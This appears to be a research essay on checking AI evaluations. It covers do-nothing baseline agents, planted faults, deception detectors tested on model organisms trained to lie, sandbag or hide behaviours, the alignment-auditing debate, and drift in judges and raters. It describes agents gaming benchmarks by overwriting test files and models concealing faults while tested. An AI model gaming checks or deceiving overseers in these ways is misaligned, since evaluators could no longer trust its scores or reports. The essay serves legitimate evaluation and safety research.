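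### Agents that do nothing

Evaluators can check a benchmark of AI agents by running it on agents whose correct scores are known. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a script that carries out the correct solution should score 100%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that some fail such tests badly.

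In τ-bench, agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies changes nothing, so it passes all of these impossible tasks. It scores 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o that attempted the requests scored 35%.

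The benchmark is supposed to measure whether an agent can look up and apply the airline's rules. The silent agent can do neither, but it still gets credit for leaving a non-refundable ticket alone because that is the correct outcome. Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately would show this, as would printing the silent agent's 38% beside every other score.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, without solving any task, by overwriting the test files. The files were in a password-protected archive, but replacing them didn't require the password. On WebArena, where agents use websites, they found that a judge model accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

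Their most detailed example is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One check looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database log, as a sign that the agent had made the database pause. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, which inflated success rates by 32.5 points. In mock runs, agents also kept passing the test for one type of attack, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found a shortcut through the test network. Closing it reduced success rates by 10 points.

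An agent that does nothing can reveal only scores that are too high. In OSWorld's web browser section, 13 of 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 points. A script with the correct solutions would have started to fail when the websites changed, but a do-nothing agent's score would have stayed the same.

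The checklist that Zhu and colleagues applied to these benchmarks recommends such a solution script, pilot runs with a close look at surprising results, and comparison with baselines. Later benchmarks have begun to use it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve on published scientific models, goes through the checklist in an appendix. After pilot runs exposed shortcuts, a separate agent was given the job of computing each score with a standard evaluator, so that the agents being tested can't grade themselves with their own code. The appendix also lists the lack of a baseline from human researchers as a gap.

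### Planting faults in models

Software engineers check how good a program's tests are by planting bugs in the program and counting how many the tests catch, a technique called mutation testing. Some safety researchers want to do the same for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They would train copies of a model to have a specific fault, such as agreeing with users' false statements, and then check whether the evaluation detects it.

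A metric should be checked against cases whose answer is known because a pass rate alone doesn't determine the true failure rate. Suppose a model passes 97% of an evaluation's scenarios. If the evaluation raises no false alarms and catches 99% of real failures, the true failure rate is about 3%. If it catches only 60%, the true rate is 5%, and if it catches only 10%, the true rate is 30%. If it instead wrongly fails 3% of good replies, the model may have no fault at all.

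Planted faults would provide the missing sensitivity, and evaluators could vary their strength to find the weakest fault that the evaluation detects. Suppose an evaluation consists of 20 conversations, recognises 80% of faulty replies, and counts a model as faulty if it flags even one. Without false alarms, its chance of detecting the fault is:

| Share of conversations in which the fault appears | Chance of detection with 20 conversations | With 200 conversations |
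|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 80% |
| 5% | 56% | over 99% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that passes the short version could easily have a fault that appears in one conversation in twenty. The long version looks much better, but evaluators also need to run it on an unaltered copy of the model. If the metric wrongly flags just 1% of good replies, a sound model will fail the long version 87% of the time, compared with 18% for the short version. The long version would therefore need a stricter rule for failure than a single flag.

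The comparison with software is imperfect because a capable model, unlike a program, might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Evaluators can plant this fault too, by training a copy of the model that misbehaves only when it detects no signs of a test. If the evaluation misses the misbehavior, they at least know that it can miss this kind of fault. However, training many altered copies of a large model is expensive, and the evaluation's sensitivity on a small model may not hold for a large one.

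Sceptics also doubt that success with planted faults carries over to real ones. Current models are bad at concealing planted flaws, and simple questioning often exposes them. An evaluation can therefore look highly sensitive even if it could not catch a model that conceals things well. Faults that arise naturally in training may also take a different form inside the model. In that case, even if an audit found every planted fault, passing it would be weak evidence that a new model is sound.

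Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects more fundamentally to measuring progress this way. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wanted the search for hidden flaws in models to become a field with measurable progress. Ngo replied that great science comes from new scientific models and concepts, which nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. Measuring a detection rate does require researchers to know already which faults to plant, and the rate won't improve when someone recognises a kind of fault that wasn't planted.

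These objections weaken the evidence from a good result much more than the evidence from a bad one. An evaluation that misses half of the crude faults its own designers planted is unlikely to do better with subtle, unplanned ones. Even with an incomplete list of faults, a laboratory can learn this before it relies on the evaluation's pass rate.

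## When the known cases are mislabelled or unlike the real ones

Missing planted faults shows that an evaluation is weak only if the faults are really there. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a specified flaw. Suppose they train one to deny a secret, but in 40% of its false denials the model doesn't believe the secret, so it isn't lying. A lie detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will then flag only 56% of the supposed lies (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05). The researchers will conclude that the detector misses nearly half of all lies, although it catches 90% of the real ones. Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that recognises false sentences, whatever the model believes, would flag every false denial and appear to catch every lie.

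### Seven families of supposed liars

Under Cooney and colleagues' definition of lying, a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the words as a reflex.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such a reflex to a dog whining at the door and then playing in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the prompt in ways that would matter to a real deceiver and checking whether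 the behaviour changes.

Few builders of model organisms have tested for belief this thoroughly. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms that anyone can download. The largest, from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief from their builders |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | do badly on tasks unless the prompt contains a password | only the behaviour itself |
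| Sandbagging Auditing Games | the same, with other odd behaviours as decoys | only the behaviour itself |
| AuditBench | hide one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations | only the behaviour itself |
| Taboo | give hints about a secret word but never say it | the word is absent from the training data, yet the hints single it out |
| Secret Side Constraint | follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to decode it | the decoded instruction is absent from the training data, yet the models follow it |
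| Soft-Trigger | do badly on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | new phrases of that kind also work |
| Gender Secret | assume that the user is male, or female, but deny knowing | the assumption also shows on new prompts where gender matters only indirectly |

Cooney and colleagues think none of this evidence is good enough to test a detector meant to support confident claims about a model's beliefs. A Taboo model, for example, might have learned which hints to give without representing anything like a secret word. The Sandbagging Auditing Games paper says its own models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

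Sheshadri and colleagues argue that many of their models readily confessed before further training taught them not to, which suggests that they were aware of their hidden behaviour. But Llama 3.3 also confesses to things it doesn't do. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary version about four AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. In another test, it answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective and no when asked whether it had a secret one. A version that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective gave the same two answers.

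Sheshadri and colleagues required a model to name its actual behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt, which is a stricter test than yes-or-no questions and better evidence of awareness. However, half of their models had been trained on thousands of documents describing the behaviour, so those models may have been repeating those documents.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a related doubt about models given this kind of narrow extra training. When researchers sampled their answers repeatedly, these models often contradicted themselves, while leading commercial models were much more consistent. A model that changes its position between samples may have no stable belief for a detector to find.

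### Thirteen models that reason about their secret

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms from two models that reason before they answer, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each of seven hidden behaviours, they wrote a system prompt telling the model to think about the behaviour openly in its reasoning but deny it in its reply. The model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers. The researchers then trained the model on the edited answers without the prompt. This produced 13 organisms rather than 14, because in one combination of model and behaviour the model didn't lie consistently enough to use.

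One model organism assumes that every user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and replies that it has no information. The researchers kept a lie for the test only if the model's reasoning showed the belief.

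A model trained on examples of such reasoning might only recite it. To check, the researchers wrote new tasks that depend on the belief but don't ask about it, such as translations that vary with the user's gender. The Gender Secret organisms acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism trained to assume a male user did so in 49% of cases, and an earlier one trained to assume a female user assumed a male user in 23%. The organisms that deliberately fail at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

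These rates needn't reach 100%, because a model can often answer sensibly without using the belief. But Cooney and colleagues report results on the new tasks only for the gender and mathematics organisms, six of the thirteen. For the other seven, which adapt four AuditBench behaviours, the only evidence of belief is the reasoning.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

The researchers tested four detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models with system prompts that instructed or tempted them to lie about trivia. Two were the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes. A third, Unrelated Questions, classifies a model by the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie. The table gives medians.

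| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The size of the drop is a little uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the figures for prompted lies as coming from the same models, but those figures don't match their results for individual models. For the two untrained Qwen models, they list balanced accuracies of 0.95 and 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.93 and 0.88 for Did-You-Lie, and 0.76 and 0.80 for Unrelated Questions. Measured from these accuracies, the drop is larger for the probes and smaller for Unrelated Questions, but all three still did much worse on trained lies.

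The lies from training were about the model's own secrets, while the lies from a prompt were about trivia, so either the training or the subject could explain why the detectors did worse on the former. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender prompts to a Qwen 3.5 without this training and tested the detectors again. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and Unrelated Questions 0.51, so these detectors fail on this kind of lie even without training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. This comparison covers one behaviour and one base model, so it may not explain the drop for other behaviours or models.

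The fourth detector, a judge based on GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had selected these lies because the model's reasoning revealed its belief, which gives an advantage to a detector that reads the reasoning. The judge's scores on prompted lies show how much it depends on the reasoning, with 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering.

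### The circularity of proving a belief

To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, and showing this is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that some method can already detect.

Suppose an organism tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 90% of those 60 but only 10% of the other 40, which is 58 lies in total. If the researchers can verify only the 60 revealed lies and test the judge on those, they will report a sensitivity of 90% when the sensitivity across all 100 lies is 58%. Testing more organisms of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 90% without moving the estimate closer to 58%.

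To address this, Cooney and colleagues verify the model's belief from its reasoning and then test detectors that don't read that reasoning, so the label and the verdict rest on different evidence. This helps with the probes. But a belief that a model spells out in its reasoning may also be easier to find in its activations, and nobody knows how strongly the two are linked. If they are linked, the probes' results, though poor, still overstate how well the probes would detect beliefs that the model doesn't spell out.

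They also list other kinds of evidence. Researchers can look for the belief in other situations, look for traces of it inside the model, or argue from how they trained the model. Each has weaknesses. Undoing a model's training to deny a belief may put the belief back, tools for reading activations are often unreliable, and a model may not adopt an implausible claim just because its prompt contains it. Combining the evidence would make a label more trustworthy, but would limit the test to beliefs that show up in several places.

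Another proposal is a contest in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another team tries to catch those models. This would show how well detectors work on models trained to evade them, which tests on the 13 organisms don't show. The first team would still have to prove that its models were lying. A capable model might also recognise the contest and lie more clumsily than it would in real use. Cooney and colleagues have not run such a contest, and leave open whether it could ever support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping".

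The circularity matters less if the goal is only to help find harmful behaviour. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could be useful even if it can't tell a lie from a reflex, and researchers would only have to show that the organism does something harmful. Cooney and colleagues think this modest use is plausible but that confident claims about beliefs are well out of reach. Smith and colleagues likewise accept labels based on reasoning for current models, but warn that these labels may not work for future ones.

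### Errors in the answer key

Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. Harm Pressure, part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of model lies, uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. If a model answers a question correctly under several harmless wordings but incorrectly when it sounds dangerous, Harm Pressure labels the wrong answer a lie told to prevent harm. This method works only if WMDP's answer key is right.

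Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual safety refusals check WMDP's answer key. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. The researchers checked some questions by hand, found a similarly high error rate, and suggest that about a third of WMDP may be mislabelled. This is a rough estimate, because they don't report how many questions they checked by hand or how they chose them.

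They then checked the Harm Pressure responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. One plausible reason for the gap is that a change in wording is more likely to change a model's answer when the question is ambiguous, and the dataset counts such changes as lies.

A wrong answer key doesn't always make the label wrong, because Llama still lied if it believed the key's mistaken answer and abandoned it under pressure. In the worst case, though, none of the 34% are lies. A perfect detector would then flag only 66% of the supposed lies, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83 even if every honest label were right. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors affected published results. They found far fewer problems in another team's version of the dataset, which uses answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7. The checker marked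 only one label in that version as wrong, and the researchers judged that label correct. The checker also flagged another 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

### How the organism was built

Even when a model organism is correctly labelled, its planted flaw can be much easier to catch than one that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their 14 behaviours into models in four ways. They used either conversations that show the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate suitable denials or with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

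An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if a judge model found the right behaviour among the ten. The agent ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools. Its average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest build (documents and imitated denials) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO).

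The build also determined which tools looked useful. One tool has a helper model write the beginnings of texts for the audited model to continue. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the easiest build, probably because models trained on documents tend to continue a text with what those documents said. On the hardest build, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Tools that use a model's activations raised the rate by an average of 6.7 points on the easiest build and lowered it by an average of 3.8 points on the hardest.

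Some of this could reflect differences in how strongly the models show their behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't equalise. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six points of a reference model.

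Szablewski and colleagues then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator model using these descriptions identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained fresh "student" models on the outputs of the first group. The rate was only 16.3% for these students and 10.8% for models that had learned the quirk during a realistic reconstruction of their normal training. The usual method of adding a quirk to a finished model may therefore leave traces that make the quirk unrealistically easy to find. These models have only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the same gaps may not appear in large models that deceive.

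However, realistic organisms aren't always harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Compared with the original model, these models kept 85.7% of its chat quality and scored only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looks. Wang and colleagues repaired much of this damage by retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then tried the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat ability, so the damage may have made the rule harder to detect with this tool.

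Wang and colleagues trained medical models to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their answers, and audited the 163 that showed the bias reliably. Among models with a racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). These correlations involve different qualities and different biases, and they don't establish a cause, but they make a simple correction for organisms that are too easy or too hard seem unlikely. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms built in many ways, and reporting how often each organism shows its behaviour.

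### Whether audit scores should steer research

These results bear on Marks's proposal to measure progress in the search for hidden flaws. He wanted researchers to build tools that raise an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. Using an agent makes the test repeatable, whereas human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Researchers could then compare methods directly. Previously, each team had often designed its own test.

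Marks attached many caveats. At the time, he knew of only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and he estimated that building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months. He also warned that if all evidence of progress came from model organisms, researchers might develop techniques that work only on them.

Ngo doubts that great science can be measured this way, and thinks a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray. In his view, the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would settle was about as hard as coming up with the theory. He wants young researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears they will instead optimise someone else's proxy.

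Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that Ngo had given no specific reason to think this one is bad. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a great way to show an insight is real, as atomic physicists did in 1945 by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

Two other safety researchers raised more practical doubts. Fabien Roger argued that most of the value lies in building good organisms. He expects a technique to succeed almost always or almost never on a given organism, so a rise in success rate from 50% to 60% would mean little to him. Marks agreed that building the organisms is the hard part, but takes intermediate scores more seriously. Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable, but his main concern was that the test models would be too unlike the dangerous ones. He doesn't expect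 the simple questioning that exposes current models to work on the systems that worry him most.

AuditBench, which Marks co-wrote, gives both sides some support. If researchers had used only its easiest build, they could have spent years improving tools that don't help with the hardest, which is the kind of misdirection Ngo fears. But they know of this difference because they measured success rates on several builds. Roger's expectation is partly right. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 or 15 with the best tools, and 8 with another tool.

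The scores seem useful for rejecting tools that fail on every build. To learn whether the other tools work on real flaws, Marks suggests also testing auditors on flaws that nobody planted, such as the excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Such tests would avoid the artefacts of planting a flaw, but researchers know about the flattery because it became obvious in use, so these tests too would include only flaws that somebody has already detected.

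## Keeping scores comparable when judges, raters or test software change

A metric that passes every check on known cases in March can be misleading by June, because the checks covered only the instrument as it was then. Since March, the provider may have updated the judge model, a colleague may have reworded the judge's prompt, or new reviewers may have joined. The evaluator may also have revised the harness (the software that runs the test) or the statistics that turn raw results into a score.

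Even rewording a prompt can change scores substantially. Zhu tested this in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper. Models from three companies wrote answers that had to have three sections, and each model then judged the other two companies' answers. The judges found the structure missing in 8 of 48 judgments when the prompt stated the format, and in 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

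Those edits changed the answers, but Zhu also changed the judge's prompt while keeping the answers the same. ChatGPT scored the same eight stored answers from Gemini under three versions of the prompt, and the mean score rose from 0 with the original version to 8 with the second and 10 with the third. ChatGPT judged the structure missing from all eight answers under the original version and from none under the later two. The wording of the prompt alone moved the score from the bottom of the scale to the top, though eight answers from one pairing of models can't establish how large such effects usually are. Zhu advises evaluators to keep the judge's version fixed and never to pool scores from different versions.

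Pinning the judge's version keeps scores comparable only temporarily if the judge belongs to another company, because that company may retire the model or change what it serves under the same name. The evaluator will eventually have to make the old judge's scores comparable with those of its replacement.

### Three ways to connect old and new scores

Suppose a laboratory has a judge model rate its assistant's answers from 0 to 10 every month, and the judge is about to change.

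The laboratory can re-score its stored outputs. It keeps every answer with its prompt, runs the new judge on all of them, and replaces the whole series of monthly scores. It also keeps the old series so that readers can see how much the scores changed. The same judge produces every score in the new series, so the scores need no conversion. The new judge still has to pass its own check on known cases. Re-scoring also can't correct for a new harness, because the harness affects what the assistant writes.

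Anchor items are a cheaper option, and they also work with human reviewers, who can't re-read years of answers:

1. Before the first round, choose a set of answers that covers the range of quality, have people label them, and never change them.
2. In every round, mix some of them in among the new answers, so that the judge or reviewers don't treat them differently.
3. Compare the anchors' average score with their average in the first round.
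4. If it has moved, subtract the movement from the new scores, or stop and find out what happened.

*Who Drifted* uses anchors for continuous monitoring. The current judge scores a random anchor at regular intervals in the stream of new items. A change in the tested system affects only the main scores, while a change in the judge also affects the anchor scores.

The remaining option is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same material for at least one round. The laboratory compares the results case by case and publishes both sets before it switches. This is the natural choice for a new harness, but it works only while the old version still runs and the models it tested are still available.

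The correction with anchors is a subtraction:

| | Earlier round | Later round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor answers | 6.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Tested model | 6.2 | 7.0 | +0.8 |

The anchors haven't changed, so their 0.5 increase must come from the judge. Subtracting it from the model's 0.8 increase leaves a gain of 0.3. This result is less certain than either change alone. If each change has a standard error of 0.15, the 95% interval around the 0.3 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7.

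The subtraction assumes that the judge's shift is the same for the anchors and the model's answers. If the new judge is more generous to long answers, and the anchors are shorter than the model's current answers, the judge might have added 0.8 to the model's answers but only 0.5 to the anchors. In that case, the model hasn't improved. Using anchors that resemble the tested answers makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

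### When the shift is not equal

Replacing a judge often does more than shift every score by the same amount. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), based on 14,882 judge calls, found that a new judge can differ in its general severity, in what it rewards and in how finely it tells answers apart, and that these can change independently. The study recommends testing the new judge on frozen anchors first. If only the severity has changed, a correction is enough. If the ranking of the answers has changed, the evaluator has to re-score, and if the new judge can no longer tell the answers apart, the evaluator should withhold its scores.

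When a new judge ranks answers differently from the old one, adding a constant to the old scores or multiplying them by a positive number can't make the rankings match. For example, if the old judge gives answer P a 6 and answer Q a 7, while the new one gives P an 8 and Q a 7, either adjustment still leaves P below Q, although the new judge ranks P higher.

A single bad anchor can also distort the correction. Educational testers have long used repeated questions to link one year's exam to the next, and *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of their methods, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide real shifts in some items and create false ones in others. Suppose that three of the laboratory's four anchors rise by 0.5 and the fourth rises by 2.5 because the new judge favors its formatting. The average shift is then 1.0, and subtracting it turns the model's gain of 0.8 into a loss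 of 0.2.

One repair is to drop the anchors that moved abnormally and recalculate. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes the tenth of the anchors that fit the link worst, and repeats this up to five times in total. In the example, dropping the odd anchor restores the gain of 0.3. The repair depends on most anchors being sound, and with only four anchors an evaluator can't be very sure which one is odd.

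### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Human reviewers' judgments also shift over time. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one control idea taken from a recent paper in their field. Each participant saw the same control both times, without knowing beforehand that it would return. Between the waves, the team fitted its idea-selecting system to the first ratings and used it to choose six ideas again from the same pool of 100.

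The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, on a scale from 0 to 10, which most studies would have reported as an improvement. The unchanged control, however, rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each participant's own shift on the control, the change in the AI ideas' score was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain disappeared once they accounted for drift in the raters' standards.

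The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The interval easily includes a real gain of 0.29, and the control's rise could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. With one control per person, the shift is hard to measure. The same participant's ratings of the same idea varied so much that a single person's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change.

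The equal-shift assumption is doubtful here too. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves, so they can serve as additional anchors. The AI ideas that weren't repeated scored 0.57 points higher in the second wave, while all six together scored 0.29 higher. If the amount of overlap was unrelated to the ratings, the average score of the repeated AI ideas must have changed by close to zero. The raters may therefore have become more generous to the human-written control but not to the AI ideas, in which case subtracting 0.44 would remove a real gain. This is a rough inference from published averages, but it shows why anchors should be of the same kind as the items under test. Zhang and colleagues recommend several repeated controls per person in future studies.

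### A stricter reviewer who hid an improvement

Changing raters can affect scores more than any drift within one rater. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches against a checklist of nine categories, such as latency and audio quality. Reviewer A scored part or all of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on.

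The raw average hardly moved, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. But B scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A did. A batch's average equals the agent's real level plus each reviewer's severity, weighted by the share of recordings that the reviewer scored:

$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's level in batch $t$, $s_{rt}$ is reviewer $r$'s share of the batch, and $\gamma_r$ is that reviewer's severity. On 10 August, reviewer B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. As a result, the raw average had risen by only 0.13 since 9 May, although the agent had improved by 0.48 on the adjusted scale. With the reviewers' severity removed, the trend over the whole period was 0.102 standard deviations a month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which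 need no adjustment, gave a trend of 0.124.

The adjustment was possible only because A and B scored recordings from the same batches. If B had replaced A on 21 May, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer score recordings from every batch. They add that each version of a judge model is also a rater, so the same rule applies when a laboratory switches judges.

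A single correction for severity would not have been enough, because the gap between A and B depended on what they were scoring. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency, where a reviewer must judge how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure. B also flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points. A firm that subtracted the same number from all of B's scores could have sent its engineers to fix the wrong problem.

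Overlapping reviewers can't reveal a shift they share. If A and B both became more lenient over the summer, the adjusted trend would rise even if the agent hadn't improved. Having them re-score some March recordings in August would have tested this. The mix of interviewees also changed, with software roles growing from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. Support tickets offer some independent evidence of improvement, since interview-related complaints per interview fell by about 7% a month from May to September. The paper is a preliminary study of one firm's agent, and its general lesson about reviewers is more reliable than its estimate of how much this agent improved.

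### METR's new software and its corrected curve

METR's time horizon has gone through several revisions of this kind. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the organisation described a larger set of tasks and a move from Vivaria, its own harness, to Inspect, one developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses:

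| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR found significantly different success rates for only two models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria, although some of these differences look large. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both harnesses. The side-by-side runs allowed METR to conclude that the software explained a relatively small share of the revisions and that the new tasks and random variation explained most of them.

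The revisions differed between models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the two versions for the seven models measured on both and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same factor. At 1.21, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, so a single conversion factor would not connect the two series. The paper estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a uniform shift would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available.

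The correction of March 2026 concerned the statistics alone. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on $\beta^2$, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

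The effect depends on where a model's results lie. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and few tasks are longer. With $\beta = 1$, the curve falls to 50% at 16 hours. With $\beta = 0.9$, the curve is flatter and falls to 50% at 18.7 hours, so the horizon is 17% longer although the results are the same. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks, the flatter curve shortens the horizon from 60 to 51 seconds.

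Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, had a smaller effect on earlier models, and generally raised the 80% horizons. Multiplying every value in an old chart by 0.8 would therefore not correct it. Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could re-score the models by refitting the curves to its existing results.

METR disclosed the correction in two places. The update log on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, has a one-line entry for 3 March about a regularization mistake. The post of 20 March gives the old formula and compares the results for all models before and after the fix. It also compares the 20% with two other sources of uncertainty. The choice of tasks alone often makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons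 by up to 35%.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it solves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave one OpenAI model two scores on the same set of games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

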